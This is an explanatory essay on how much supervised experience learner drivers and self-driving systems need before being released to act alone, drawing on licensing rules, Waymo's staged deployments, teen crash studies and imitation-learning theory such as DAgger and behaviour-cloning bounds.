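# How much supervised experience a human or machine learner needs before working unsupervised, and how the decision is made

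## What it means to release a learner from supervision

Some skills are too dangerous to learn alone. People learning to drive, fly or operate on patients first practise with someone who can correct a mistake or take over, and engineers put driving software through a similar period before it carries passengers by itself. This practice is supervised experience. Release is the decision to let the learner, human or machine, act without the supervisor. Driving is an unusually clear example because in California the same agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), has to approve both teenage drivers and self-driving cars, under quite different rules.

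### Two paths to driving alone

A Californian teenager can apply for a learner's permit at fifteen and a half, after a driver education course, and gets it by passing a written test and a vision test. Under the rules in the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, the learner must then hold the permit for at least six months and practice for at least 50 hours, ten of them at night, beside a licensed driver of 25 or older who sits close enough to take control. The DMV's *Teen Driver Roadmap* also lists six hours of lessons at a driving school and includes a reminder for families to log the hours. The learner can then take the driving test at sixteen or later, and has three attempts before having to apply again.

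A learner who passes the driving test gets a provisional licence. For the first twelve months, the new driver may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., or carry passengers under 20 unless a parent or another older licensed driver is in the car, with exceptions for work, school and medical need. The limits then end. Every American state has some version of this scheme, called graduated licensing, and the University of Maryland School of Law's *Summary of State Laws Addressing the Supervised Driving Requirement* lists the usual phases as a learner's permit, a provisional licence and an unrestricted one.

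Developers first train a driving system on recorded drives and run it in simulated traffic, where its mistakes hurt nobody. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, now offers driverless taxi rides in more than ten cities. It uses its simulator for both training and testing. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Critic" that works with the simulator, evaluating the driving and looking for weaknesses. Waymo also uses Genie 3, a model trained on a wide range of video, to simulate situations that none of its cars has encountered (Waymo, 2026).

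Self-driving cars are released from supervision in stages. When Waymo came to Minneapolis in November 2025, a spokesperson said that human drivers would first map the city, and that the cars would then drive themselves, starting downtown, with a trained specialist, generally called a safety driver, in the driver's seat (Axios, *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis*, 2025). The next stage is to remove the safety driver. Waymo (2026) announced this step in the summer of 2026 for San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with employees as the first passengers and the public to follow. California's rules require a company to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

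*Even Self-Driving Cars Need Driver Education* (Zmud, 2018) argues that self-driving cars need practice, as teenagers do, but can pool what they learn, so no single car has to learn everything for itself. Because the cars share software, releasing a new version also puts any faults it has into every car in the fleet, whereas releasing a teenager puts only one new driver on the road.

### Being good enough, and being known to be

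The question of how much practice is enough combines how much experience a learner needs to become competent with how much someone else needs to see before they can reasonably believe the learner is competent.

Suppose a sixteen-year-old girl has driven on her family's ranch since she was twelve and is already as safe as a careful adult. She would crash on average once in 100,000 miles, while a classmate who is not ready would crash once in 20,000. (These rates are invented for the arithmetic.) Each of them practices for 50 hours at an average of 20 miles an hour, which makes 1,000 miles. If crashes come at random at those rates, the girl has a 99% chance of finishing without one and the classmate has a 95% chance, so their records will very likely look the same. The girl needs no more practice, but a supervisor who had only the crash record would have to watch her for much longer to tell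 that she is ready.

A parent or an examiner can watch whether a learner driver checks her mirrors and how large a gap she waits for, as well as whether she crashes. These observations reduce the amount of driving needed to judge whether she is safe, though she still needs just as much practice to become safe. Much of the ingenuity in testing driving systems likewise goes into finding evidence that arrives sooner than accidents do.

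Supervision makes it harder to gather evidence that a learner is ready to work alone. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016), a review of research on the learner period, cites one of the few studies of how long people take to learn basic car handling, which found that most need only about six hours. Nobody knows how long harder skills take, such as judging other drivers' intentions or staying attentive, partly because parents and instructors "co-drive". They tell the learner to slow down before the turn, point out the pedestrian and forbid the phone. This keeps the learner safe but hides what the learner would have done alone, so an hour of practice can teach a lot and still give little evidence of readiness. Attention is especially hard to assess, because no responsible supervisor lets a learner's mind wander to find out what happens.

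Companies developing self-driving cars face the same gap. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that by September 2020 Waymo's cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of those miles were driverless. Nearly everything the company knew about how its cars would behave alone came from simulation or from drives with someone ready to take over. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that better AI is not enough to deploy such cars safely at scale, and that the goal from the start was "demonstrably safe AI". His remark is partly aimed at competitors that rely on a single end-to-end model, but improving an AI is still different from showing that it is safe.

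Unlike a teenager, a self-driving system can change in competence overnight, for better or worse, when its software is updated. Its record of past miles then describes the old version. For this reason, Webb and colleagues describe readiness as something Waymo decides repeatedly, both when the safety driver leaves and when the software is upgraded or the hardware undergoes a major change.

### Three ways to set the point of release

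The simplest rule, a fixed amount of practice, fails because the same number of hours leaves one learner ready and another dangerous. Queensland requires 100 hours of supervised driving and Victoria 120, while 50 is usual in the United States. Simons-Morton and Ehsani find no empirical basis for any of these amounts. California requires 50 hours from learners under 18 and none from those 18 or older. The hours are also hard to check because in many states a parent certifies them.

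A second approach is to test performance, regardless of how much the learner has practiced. A test fails if it doesn't sample the situations that later cause harm. US states with harder driving tests do not have lower crash rates, according to a federal report cited by Simons-Morton and Ehsani, but the report also found that the tests differ little between states, so any effect would be hard to detect. The ordinary driving test is even weaker for a machine. Webb and colleagues call it too low a bar because it covers basic skills in normal traffic and leaves out imminent crashes and vehicle failures. An examiner on a short drive can also assume that a teenager has ordinary human knowledge, such as what a child chasing a ball is likely to do next, but cannot assume this of software.

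The remaining option is to judge the evidence as a whole: simulation results, supervised miles, hazard analysis, and expert opinion about how they fit together. Waymo does this, and its standard is the absence of "unreasonable risk". Such a judgement fails when the people making it want a particular answer and outsiders cannot reconstruct how they reached it. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) partly addresses this problem by publishing the company's release criteria. However, in 2020 Webb and colleagues kept the specific scenarios and measures of the company's collision-avoidance tests proprietary, and engineers can honestly disagree about what counts as "unreasonable".

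Actual schemes combine the three. The Californian teenager needs supervised hours, a passed test, and a parent who signs the application and can later cancel the licence. The developer of a driving system needs a minimum mileage and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

### Who is driving, and where

A teenager practises driving while an expert watches, but a machine often starts by learning from recordings of an expert. In imitation learning, engineers use these recordings, called demonstrations, to train a system to choose the actions that the expert chose in the same situations. Waymo's research model EMMA is trained this way. According to AI Engineer's (2025) account of a talk on the model, EMMA receives video from eight cameras and a routing instruction in words, such as a left turn at the next intersection,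 and outputs the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds. The correct positions come from the log of where the car actually went, so nobody has to label anything by hand. This makes demonstrations cheaper than supervised practice, which requires a paid adult in every car. However, only supervised driving shows what the system does when it controls the car, because a demonstration records what the expert did.

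Engineers use levels to describe how much of the driving a system has taken on. The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a professional body for vehicle engineers. Two of them matter most here.

- Driver assistance, or Level 2, steers and brakes while a human watches the road and remains responsible. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of traffic jam assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at its distance in a freeway jam while the driver stands ready to take control at any time.
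- Driverless operation, or Level 4, means that the system does all the driving within set conditions and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails, without expecting any human to step in.

At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. Level 5 would be driverless operation that is not limited to set conditions.

Those conditions, called the operating domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the designers built the system. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of one feature that might work only in freeway traffic jams and another that might work only in a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A Waymo car will not accept a destination outside its area, and if it runs into conditions beyond its design, it has to recognise them and stop safely. A claim that a car can drive itself therefore needs to specify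 where and when.

A customer using driver assistance and a safety driver testing a Level 4 system both sit behind the wheel while the car steers. The customer's supervision is a permanent part of the product, whereas the company hopes to end the need for a safety driver. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the safety driver as a licensed person in the driver's seat who monitors the road and the system and can take over at any moment. The same rules set stricter requirements for this supervisor than for a person supervising a teenage learner. The safety driver must have held a licence for three years, have caused no injury crash in that time, and have completed the company's training, which includes practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

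Releasing a self-driving car from supervision removes the safety driver, who could have grabbed the wheel in time, but it does not remove every human from the operation. When a Waymo car encounters something it cannot interpret, it can send a question to remote staff, who may explain the scene or tell the car to pull over but do not steer it.

### Why release is usually partial

A learner can be released from supervision in some conditions before others. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but did not take paying passengers on freeways until November 2025. Waymo (2024) announced driverless freeway trips around Phoenix for employees only. The company tested freeway rides with employees and their guests for more than a year before offering them to some customers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides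 in self-driving cars* (2025). Graduated licensing also gives new drivers independence in stages. Drivers in the middle stage face limits on night driving in every state but Vermont, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association's *Teen and Novice Drivers*.

Evidence from one domain carries over only partly to another. A car has to see much further ahead on a freeway than on a street with a 25-mile-an-hour limit, so a clean record on such streets is weak evidence that it can drive safely on freeways. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) reports that its software has fewer local peculiarities to adapt to with each new city, though it gives no figures. A new vehicle model can also require a period of supervision. In July 2026 Waymo was driving its Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a specialist on board, which Quartz (2026) describes as the company's usual step before driverless use of a new model.

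The other reason to release a learner partially is that any release may be a mistake, and a small one does less harm. Webb and colleagues start with a small area and few trips, then expand as the system performs as expected, an approach they call "purposeful gradualism". A partial release also provides evidence of how the learner acts alone, which can't be observed under supervision. New drivers crash most in their first months without a supervisor, so there is a case for spending those months on easier roads and in daylight.

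California also lifts its limits on teenage drivers and driverless cars in different ways. A teenager's night restriction lapses after a year, without any check on whether the driver has learned to drive well at night. A company testing driverless cars must log more supervised miles and apply for a change to its permit before it can use a new type of road or a new area, change its hours, or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Under the California DMV rules, the state may also shrink a company's fleet or territory after an incident, or require it to put the safety driver back in the car.

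## What crash records show about newly licensed human drivers

Learner drivers rarely crash, but their crash rate jumps when they start driving without an adult, then falls over the following months. Pnina Gershon and colleagues (2018) measured the jump by fitting cameras and sensors to the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia. They recorded the teenagers from the learner's permit to the end of their first year driving alone, along with 131 parents driving the same cars. In their first three months with a licence, the teenagers had crashes and near-crashes at eight times the rate of their last three months on the permit, according to NICHD's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*, a release from the American research institute behind the study. A near-crash is one avoided only by a last-moment manoeuvre. On the permit, the teenagers' rate had been similar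 to the adults'.

Crashes alone rose after licensing by a smaller and less certain factor than eight. Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues (2020), in *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers’ Crash Risk During the First Year*, counted nine crashes in this group during the whole learner period and 49 in the first year of unsupervised driving. Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025) gives the distances as nearly 110,000 miles and 380,000 miles, so the crash rate rose by about 60%, from one per 12,000 miles with a supervisor to one per 7,800 without. The real rise was probably larger, because the 49 exclude light contacts such as tyre strikes, which the nine may include. Still, much of the eightfold increase must come from near-crashes, and from comparing only the quarters just before and just after licensing.

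In the study by Gershon and colleagues, teenagers' rate of crashes and near-crashes stayed level through the first year instead of falling as expected. But 90 drivers are too few to measure month-by-month changes, and larger sets of records do show a decline. *Effects of lowering the age limit for driver training* (Sagberg and Gregersen, 2004), which compares Norway and Sweden, reports that crash risk dropped by about half in the first 8 to 10 months after licensing. The decline looks gentler in Ohio, where new drivers under 25 had about 15 police-reported crashes per 1,000 drivers in each of the first two months and about 11 in each of the next ten. These rates are per driver, and new drivers may well drive more miles as the year goes on, which would hide some of the improvement.

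New drivers get older as they gain experience, so either could explain the fall in crashes. Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) used New Jersey records to separate the two in *Young driver crash rates by licensing age, driving experience, and license phase*. Young drivers there had 229 crashes per 10,000 drivers in their first month, according to the AAA Foundation, a road safety charity. The rate was highest among those licensed at exactly 17, and it fell less steeply among those who waited. After six months of experience, though, waiting brought no further benefit, and at every age the more experienced drivers crashed less. Experience therefore matters apart from age, which leaves the question of whether drivers have to gain it by driving alone.

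### Sweden and Norway change the practice age

In September 1993 Sweden lowered the age at which people could start practising driving from 17½ to 16 and left the licensing age at 18. The reform is a natural experiment because researchers didn't assign teenagers to practise more, but the law changed for everyone at once, which lets researchers compare people before and after it.

Between 45% and 50% of the age group chose to start practising early. They practised for 118 hours on average, while those who still began late practised for 41. The average across both groups was just under 80 hours, up from 47 under the old rules. The 16-year-olds had no more crashes per hour of practice than older learners.

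Published figures for the effect on crashes range from 15% to 46%, mostly because they cover different groups of drivers. Crashes per kilometre fell by about 15% among all new drivers, and Sagberg and Gregersen give 17% for police-reported crashes in the first two years after licensing. The larger figures cover only the early starters, whose risk was about 40% lower, or 35% after adjusting for social background. Ehsani and colleagues cite a ratio that amounts to a 46% reduction for this group. The effect among all new drivers was smaller because the late starters, who made up about half of them, did not improve.

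The result may reflect self-selection. Families that begin lessons two years before the licensing age may be more careful, or better off, than those that wait until the last few months, and their children might have crashed less anyway. Adjusting for social background removed five of the 40 points, but it could not account for unrecorded differences, such as how cautious a teenager is.

Self-selection probably explains only a small part of the early starters' advantage, judging by the national crash rate. If early practice had done nothing and the reform had merely sorted the careful teenagers into one group, the late starters would have done worse than new drivers did before 1993, and the national rate would have stayed the same. Instead, the late starters did about as well as new drivers had before, and the national rate fell by 15% to 17%. If that whole fall came from the 45% to 50% who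 started early, their own risk must have fallen by 30% to 38%, which is close to the adjusted figure of 35%. This reasoning assumes that nothing else made Swedish roads safer for new drivers at the same time.

Norway lowered its practice age to 16 in 1994, with much less effect than in Sweden. Crash risk fell by 2%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Norwegian learners had also increased their practice by less than Swedish ones, partly, Sagberg and Gregersen suggest, because Swedes had a stronger tradition of practising privately, outside driving schools. Permission to practise longer evidently does little unless families use it. Two countries provide limited evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if the extra practice itself reduced crash risk in Sweden.

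### Do rules about practice hours work?

Legal minimums are a cruder way to increase practice. Virginia requires 45 hours of supervised driving, Ohio 50 and Pennsylvania 65, all well below the 118 hours that Swedish learners who started early did voluntarily.

Families do not reliably meet even these numbers. In the National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025), Charlie Klauer and colleagues returned to the Virginia recordings and split 82 of the teenagers into a group that practised more, averaging 52.7 hours, and a group that practised less, averaging 17. Virginia also requires ten hours of practice at night, but the groups averaged only 7.4 and 1.9 hours. Ehsani and colleagues found that individual totals ranged from about 4 to 211 hours. The cameras recorded only one car per family, so some learners will have practised more than these figures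 show. Even so, the results of studies that compare places with different rules depend partly on how many parents comply.

Ehsani and colleagues review the existing studies of supervised practice and later crashes, which have mixed results. In Queensland, none of the girls who had learned under the 100-hour rule reported a crash, compared with 6.6% of girls who had learned with no minimum, and boys who had learned under the rule reported fewer traffic offences. New Zealanders who kept their learner licence beyond the minimum period reported about a third fewer crashes. An American study of 911 teenagers found no link between crashes and the miles practised or the months on a permit. In Britain, learners who had spent at least two hours on busy town-centre roads or in bad weather reported fewer crashes later, which suggests that the kind of practice matters too. All of these studies relied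 on people to remember their own practice and admit to their crashes.

The Virginia recordings avoid that weakness, but two teams have drawn different conclusions from them. Ehsani and colleagues found that practice hours were not significantly related to crashes in the first year of driving alone, but that learners who drove on a larger share of their days with a permit had fewer crashes. Klauer and colleagues found that the teenagers with more practice had 12 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 hours after getting their licences, compared with 17 for the rest. They call this the first statistically significant evidence that the amount of supervised practice reduces such events.

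The two studies' estimates are closer than their conclusions. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, an extra 38 hours of practice went with about 23% fewer crashes, though the margin of error just reached zero. Klauer and colleagues compared two groups whose practice differed by about 36 hours and whose crashes and near-crashes differed by about 30%. Counting near-crashes gave them more events to analyze, but their model left out differences between individual drivers. It therefore treated events as independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is when a few drivers have many of the events. Of the 82 teenagers, 11 had more than one crash in the first year, and together they accounted for most of the 49 crashes.

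The teenagers who practised more also drove more after getting their licences, so their lower rate per hour may partly reflect what they learned from driving alone. The Virginia data are best taken as weak support for the Swedish result, from a group of teenagers whose practice was actually measured.

### Ohio's youngest drivers, and a trial still under way

Some states require professional lessons as well as practice with a parent. In Ohio, applicants under 18 must do 24 hours of classes, 8 hours on the road with a driving school and 50 hours of practice, and must hold a permit for six months. Applicants who wait until 18 can take the tests without doing any of this.

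Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) used this dividing line in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*. They studied all 136,643 people under 25 who first attempted the Ohio road test in 2018 and linked police crash reports to those who passed.

| Age when licensed | Training and practice required | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 12 months |
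|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | Yes | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | No | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | No | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | No | 27.2 | 130.5 |

Drivers licensed at 16 had the lowest crash rate in this table, level with people licensed in their early twenties, so youth alone does not explain the crashes. They also did better on the road test: 22% failed at the first attempt, compared with 37% of 18-year-olds. After adjusting for neighbourhood income and education, time on the permit and test performance, Walshe and colleagues found that drivers licensed at 16 had 27% fewer crashes in the first two months than those licensed at 18, and 19% fewer over the year.

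The comparison can't show which of the rules for younger drivers helped, or how much. A newly licensed 16-year-old in Ohio has taken lessons, practised and held a permit for a long time, and also faces limits on night driving that an 18-year-old does not. The records contain no mileage, so the youngest drivers may have crashed less partly because they drove less. People who wait until 18 also differ from those who don't. Many cannot easily get a car or pay for lessons, and the researchers knew only the average income and education in each driver's neighbourhood, not the driver's own.

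Random assignment would deal with most of this, but for decades the only trial of professional lessons to use it was one in DeKalb, Georgia, published in 1983. A later reanalysis found that the trained drivers had 13% fewer crashes in their first six months, but the benefit did not last into the following years. Many states took this as a reason to stop requiring lessons. Since new drivers crash most in those early months, even a six-month benefit may be valuable. But the trial predates mobile phones and graduated licensing, and it did not measure how much anyone drove.

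A new trial, called DRIVER, is under way in Pennsylvania, which requires 65 hours of practice but no professional lessons. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2025), in *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, describe the design. They are assigning about 1,000 learners aged 16 and 17 at random to one of three programmes:

- six hours on the road with a professional instructor;
- about two hours of online training in spotting hazards and keeping attention on the road;
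- about two hours of online lessons on vehicle maintenance and seat belts, which serve as the control.

A phone app then records how often each new driver brakes hard, per 100 miles, during the first two months of driving alone. The researchers use hard braking as a proxy for crashes, which would be too rare to compare in groups of 333. They expect the short online course to reduce risk more than the six hours in a car, because it directly addresses the errors that cause most early crashes. The trial has no results yet, and the team does not expect to finish before December 2027. It will not show how many hours a learner needs, because it varies the kind of training while the state's 65-hour rule applies to everyone.

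### What changes when the supervisor leaves

A teenager is no worse at driving the day after getting a licence than the day before, so the jump in risk must come mostly from the absence of a supervising adult and the driver's new freedom to choose the speed, route and passengers. The slower fall in risk that follows is a better sign of learning.

Teenagers take more risks once they start driving alone. Gershon and colleagues recorded four times as much hard braking, rapid acceleration and sharp turning in the first three months of driving alone as in the last three months on a learner's permit. Klauer and colleagues found that, compared with the permit period, the odds of speeding were 3.5 times higher in the first six months of driving alone and 3.9 times higher in the next six. The later fall in crashes is therefore hard to attribute to more cautious driving. Teenagers seem to keep speeding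 but get better at avoiding crashes.

Much of that improvement probably comes from better hazard anticipation, which means recognising a threat as it develops, such as a lane about to close or a child about to run into the street. *HazAPP* (O’Neal, Mucciolo and colleagues, 2026) cites research attributing more than 45% of new drivers' crashes to failing to anticipate and respond to a hazard. Parents could teach this skill but mostly don't. In recordings of practice drives, they talk about handling the car and finding the way, and their advice on handling tends to come after a mistake. A parent who sees a car door about to open may just say "slow down", and the learner may slow down without ever finding out what the hazard was.

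O'Neal and colleagues are testing an online course that teaches parents to talk about hazards before they become urgent. They enrolled 103 pairs of parents and teenagers, 102 of which completed the study, and assigned about half of the parents to the course. The pairs then drove a simulated route containing 17 hazards. The trial measures what the parents say and how the teenagers drive in the simulator, so it will not show directly whether the course prevents crashes on the road.

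A new driver also has little attention to spare. Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe three overlapping stages in learning any complex skill: knowing what to do, learning to do it in varied conditions, and doing it without conscious thought. Someone who still has to think about the gears has less attention left for cyclists. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, interviewed 13 new British drivers roughly once a month after they passed their tests. All said the car got easier to control over the first two months, and one compared controlling it to walking. Seven said that changing cars after the test had set them back.

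The interviews also suggest why a supervisor is hard to replace. These drivers had judged gaps in traffic throughout their lessons, but they said it felt different without an instructor to support the decision. At first they waited for enormous gaps. Then some pulled out when they shouldn't have, noticed the mistake, and adjusted. All 13 said they drove faster as the months went by. Accounts from 13 volunteers, none of whom had crashed, cannot show what prevents crashes in general, but they fit the idea that some of the learning depends on being the only person responsible.

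An adult in the passenger seat still seems to help after the teenager is licensed. In the Virginia recordings, the rate of crashes and near-crashes was lowest with an adult aboard and highest when the teenager was alone. Rapaport, a health reporter, quotes Gershon making the same point about parents, who are presumably no longer teaching by then. The trips also differ, since a teenager might drive to a grandparent's house with their mother but drive home from a party without her. Adults were present for nearly 90% of trips during the permit period but fewer than 8% afterwards.

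### Can more supervised hours replace driving alone?

Sagberg and Gregersen conclude that supervised practice may reduce later crash risk about as much as the same amount of driving alone, with far fewer crashes during the practice itself because someone is there to prevent them.

A rough calculation gives some support to the idea that an hour of supervised practice lowers risk about as much as an hour of driving alone. The Virginia teenagers drove alone for about 15 hours a month, or 120 to 150 hours over 8 to 10 months. If risk halves over that many hours and falls at a steady rate, 71 hours should cut it by about 30%. The Swedish early starters did 71 more hours of supervised practice than learners under the old rules, and their risk was about 35% lower. The match could be luck, because the calculation applies American driving hours to Scandinavian crash rates, and risk actually falls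 faster at first than it does later. If it holds, a learner would need about 120 to 150 supervised hours beyond the usual amount to start as safe as today's new drivers are after 8 to 10 months. Most families would struggle to provide that, given how many in Virginia fell short of 45 hours.

The way crash risk falls after licensing suggests that supervised practice does not fully replace solo driving. Sagberg and Gregersen found that risk fell month by month in much the same way after the reforms as before them. In Sweden, extra practice lowered the whole risk curve, but new drivers still started high and improved quickly. If supervised hours taught everything that solo hours do, drivers who began practising early should have started further along the curve, where it is flatter. This evidence is not decisive, because about half of Swedish novices had not practised more, and their steep curve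 would have been mixed in with the rest. But Gershon, in the NICHD release, gives a plausible reason to expect a limit, which is that teenagers cannot learn some skills until they drive without their parents.

How parents supervise may also matter. Ehsani and colleagues found that learners who made more handling errors in their first ten hours of practice, such as losing control of the car, later had fewer crashes when driving alone. Perhaps their parents let them try harder things, or perhaps they learned from the mistakes. Either way, a supervisor who prevents every mistake may be giving up some of the benefit of practice. Learners who braked and cornered harshly while on a permit, however, crashed more afterwards.

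Graduated licensing assumes that new drivers still have more to learn after supervision ends, so it limits night driving and passengers during the months when they are learning alone. Simons-Morton and Ehsani conclude that these laws, especially the stricter ones, reduce crashes, and that no other policy has clearly done so for young drivers. They also say that nobody knows how much of the benefit comes from extra practice, from starting later or from the limits themselves. Some of it comes from teenagers driving less, which prevents crashes without improving their driving.

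Countries that license drivers at 18 or later have also mostly not adopted these schemes. In Ohio, a new driver of 18 is exempt from both the training and the limits, although 18 is the age with the worst crash record in the state. For drivers the rules do cover, supervision still ends on a single day. Bruce Simons-Morton, one of the researchers on the Gershon study, has suggested withdrawing it more gradually over the first few months, and Klauer and colleagues advise parents to keep riding along occasionally. Parents can also supervise from a distance. In *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, a randomised trial, teenagers who got automatic feedback on their driving, and whose parents were trained to discuss it with them, had 78 risky events per 1,000 miles, compared with 101 in the control group. Teenagers who got only the feedback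 had 106, no better than the control group.

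## How many demonstrations learning theory says an imitator needs

Learning theory derives how many examples a learner needs from assumptions about the learner and the task. Crash records show how new drivers do after a given amount of practice, but not why that amount was enough. Learning theory also explains why a machine that copies an expert can still be unable to deal with its own small mistakes after training on a huge amount of recorded good driving.

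### The basic bound

Suppose an expert driver follows one of M candidate rules, each of which gives an action for every situation. The learner sees n examples, picked at random, and adopts any rule that fits them all. Call a rule bad if it would disagree with the expert in more than a fraction e of situations. A bad rule fits one random example with probability at most 1 − e, and fits all n with probability at most (1 − e)ⁿ, which is no more than exp(−en). There are at most M bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most M × exp(−en). To keep that chance below some small number δ, the learner needs

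n ≥ ln(M/δ) / e

With a million candidate rules, a learner needs about 1,700 examples to reach an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Going from a million rules to a billion adds only about 700, because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. Raising the confidence to 99.5% adds about 230. But cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many examples.

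The derivation assumes that the learner will face situations from the same source as its examples. This is reasonable for software that sorts photographs, since mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next. But a car that steers slightly wrong changes what its camera sees a moment later, and it may end up in a position that no example covers because the expert was never there.

### How small errors grow

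Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a learner to copy recordings of an expert. If a learner trained this way to drive drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it may drift further, because the expert kept to the middle of the lane and the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the kerb.

Let T be the number of decisions in a journey, and let e be the imitator's average error rate in the situations the expert meets. Each wrong decision carries a penalty of 1. The worst case then follows in three steps.

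1. The chance that the copy makes at least one mistake while still on the expert's path is at most T × e.
2. After that mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went. Nothing in its training settles what it does there, so it could get every remaining decision wrong, up to T of them.
3. The expected cost is therefore at most Te × T, or T²e.

On a journey of 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.00001, the chance of a mistake is 1%. A mistake can cost up to 1,000, so the expected cost can reach 10. If the copy could correct each mistake before its next decision, the expected cost would be Te, or 0.01. When the average is 10, all the harm falls on one journey in 100, which goes wrong almost from the start, while the other 99 are flawless.

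Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the T²e bound, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that for some tasks the cost really does grow this fast. Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), has the expert label situations that the learner got itself into:

1. The expert drives, and the engineers train a first copy on the recordings.
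2. The copy drives, and the expert marks what the right action would have been at each moment.
3. The engineers add these labelled moments to all the earlier data and train a new copy on the whole set.
4. They repeat the last two steps, then keep whichever copy does best on a separate check.

In the early rounds, the expert can also make some decisions, so that a poor first imitator doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never encounter.

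Ross and colleagues show that this reduces the expected cost to about uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately. The value of u is small for a slight drift, which the expert can correct within seconds, but not for pulling out in front of a lorry. In the worst case u is as large as T, so the bound is T²e again. It is also harder to make e small here, because e is the error rate in the learner's own situations, which are messier than the expert's. The comparison of 10 with 0.01 therefore assumes that mistakes are easy to undo and that the learner performs equally well in the expert's situations and its own.

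The team tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Extra laps by the human expert did not help a learner that only copied the expert, because the laps were nearly identical and none included a recovery. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15. In a Super Mario game, learners that only copied the expert kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle and never showed what to do when standing right up against one.

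DAgger is still a standard remedy, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), but it is awkward to use on physical machines because the half-trained learner is in control while the expert only labels. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues let the human take over instead in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018). In their simulator, a person first demonstrated landing a drone on a small pad, then watched the drone try and took the joystick whenever it went wrong. Each takeover became new training data. This method matched the performance of demonstrations alone with 32% less data on average. It is also much closer to how a parent supervises a learner driver. On this account, supervised practice keeps the learner safe and also produces examples of recovery that watching an expert would not provide.

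### When plain copying is enough

For more than a decade the usual lesson from this work was that copying is inherently wasteful on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the apparent waste came from the analysis. Their strongest guarantee for plain copying holds under four conditions:

- the expert's rule is among the candidates;
- the learner uses one rule throughout the journey, with no separate rule for each moment;
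- the expert always does the same thing in the same situation;
- training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the copy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice.

The expected cost is then at most 8R × ln(2M/δ)/n, where n is the number of complete recorded journeys and R is the maximum cost of a journey. If all that matters is whether the car crashed, R is 1 and the bound doesn't depend on the journey's length. If every decision can add one unit of cost, R equals T, and the bound grows with T instead of T².

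The proof considers whole journeys. Until the copy first disagrees with the expert, both are on the same path, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere along the way is the same whether one follows the copy or the expert. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to reduce that chance. The T²e bound still holds for a given error rate, but the error rate falls faster with each recorded journey than the older argument allowed. With a million candidate rules, 95% confidence and journeys of 1,000 decisions, guaranteeing an expected loss of at most 10 takes about 1.7 million recorded journeys under the older argument and about 14,000 under the newer bound.

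Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better in every case. Their experimental results mostly matched the theory. Imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks, but imitators trained to close strings of brackets did worse on longer strings, apparently because those require a more complicated rule.

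In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) argue that correcting the learner can still help. They object to counting by journeys, which treats 1,000 labels on one drive as a single unit, although a learner might need help at only a few moments. Instead, they have the expert label individual moments from the learner's own driving. If mistakes are easy to undo, this needs fewer labels than copying, and it remains the better choice until a label takes R/u times as much effort as a recorded moment. On several of four simulated robot tasks, their method matched or beat plain copying with half the labels.

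### Why driving may not meet the conditions

The condition that the expert's rule is among the candidates is probably the hardest to meet. A human driver may respond to a siren or to the memory of a cyclist now hidden behind a van, and no rule that uses only the current camera image can reproduce that response. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that when no candidate matches the expert exactly, the error again depends on journey length, and standard training can produce an error larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to T. The recordings contain enough information to avoid this, but the known method for extracting it is impractical. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in which copying got markedly worse on longer tasks when the copy could not fully represent the expert,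 while DAgger deteriorated less.

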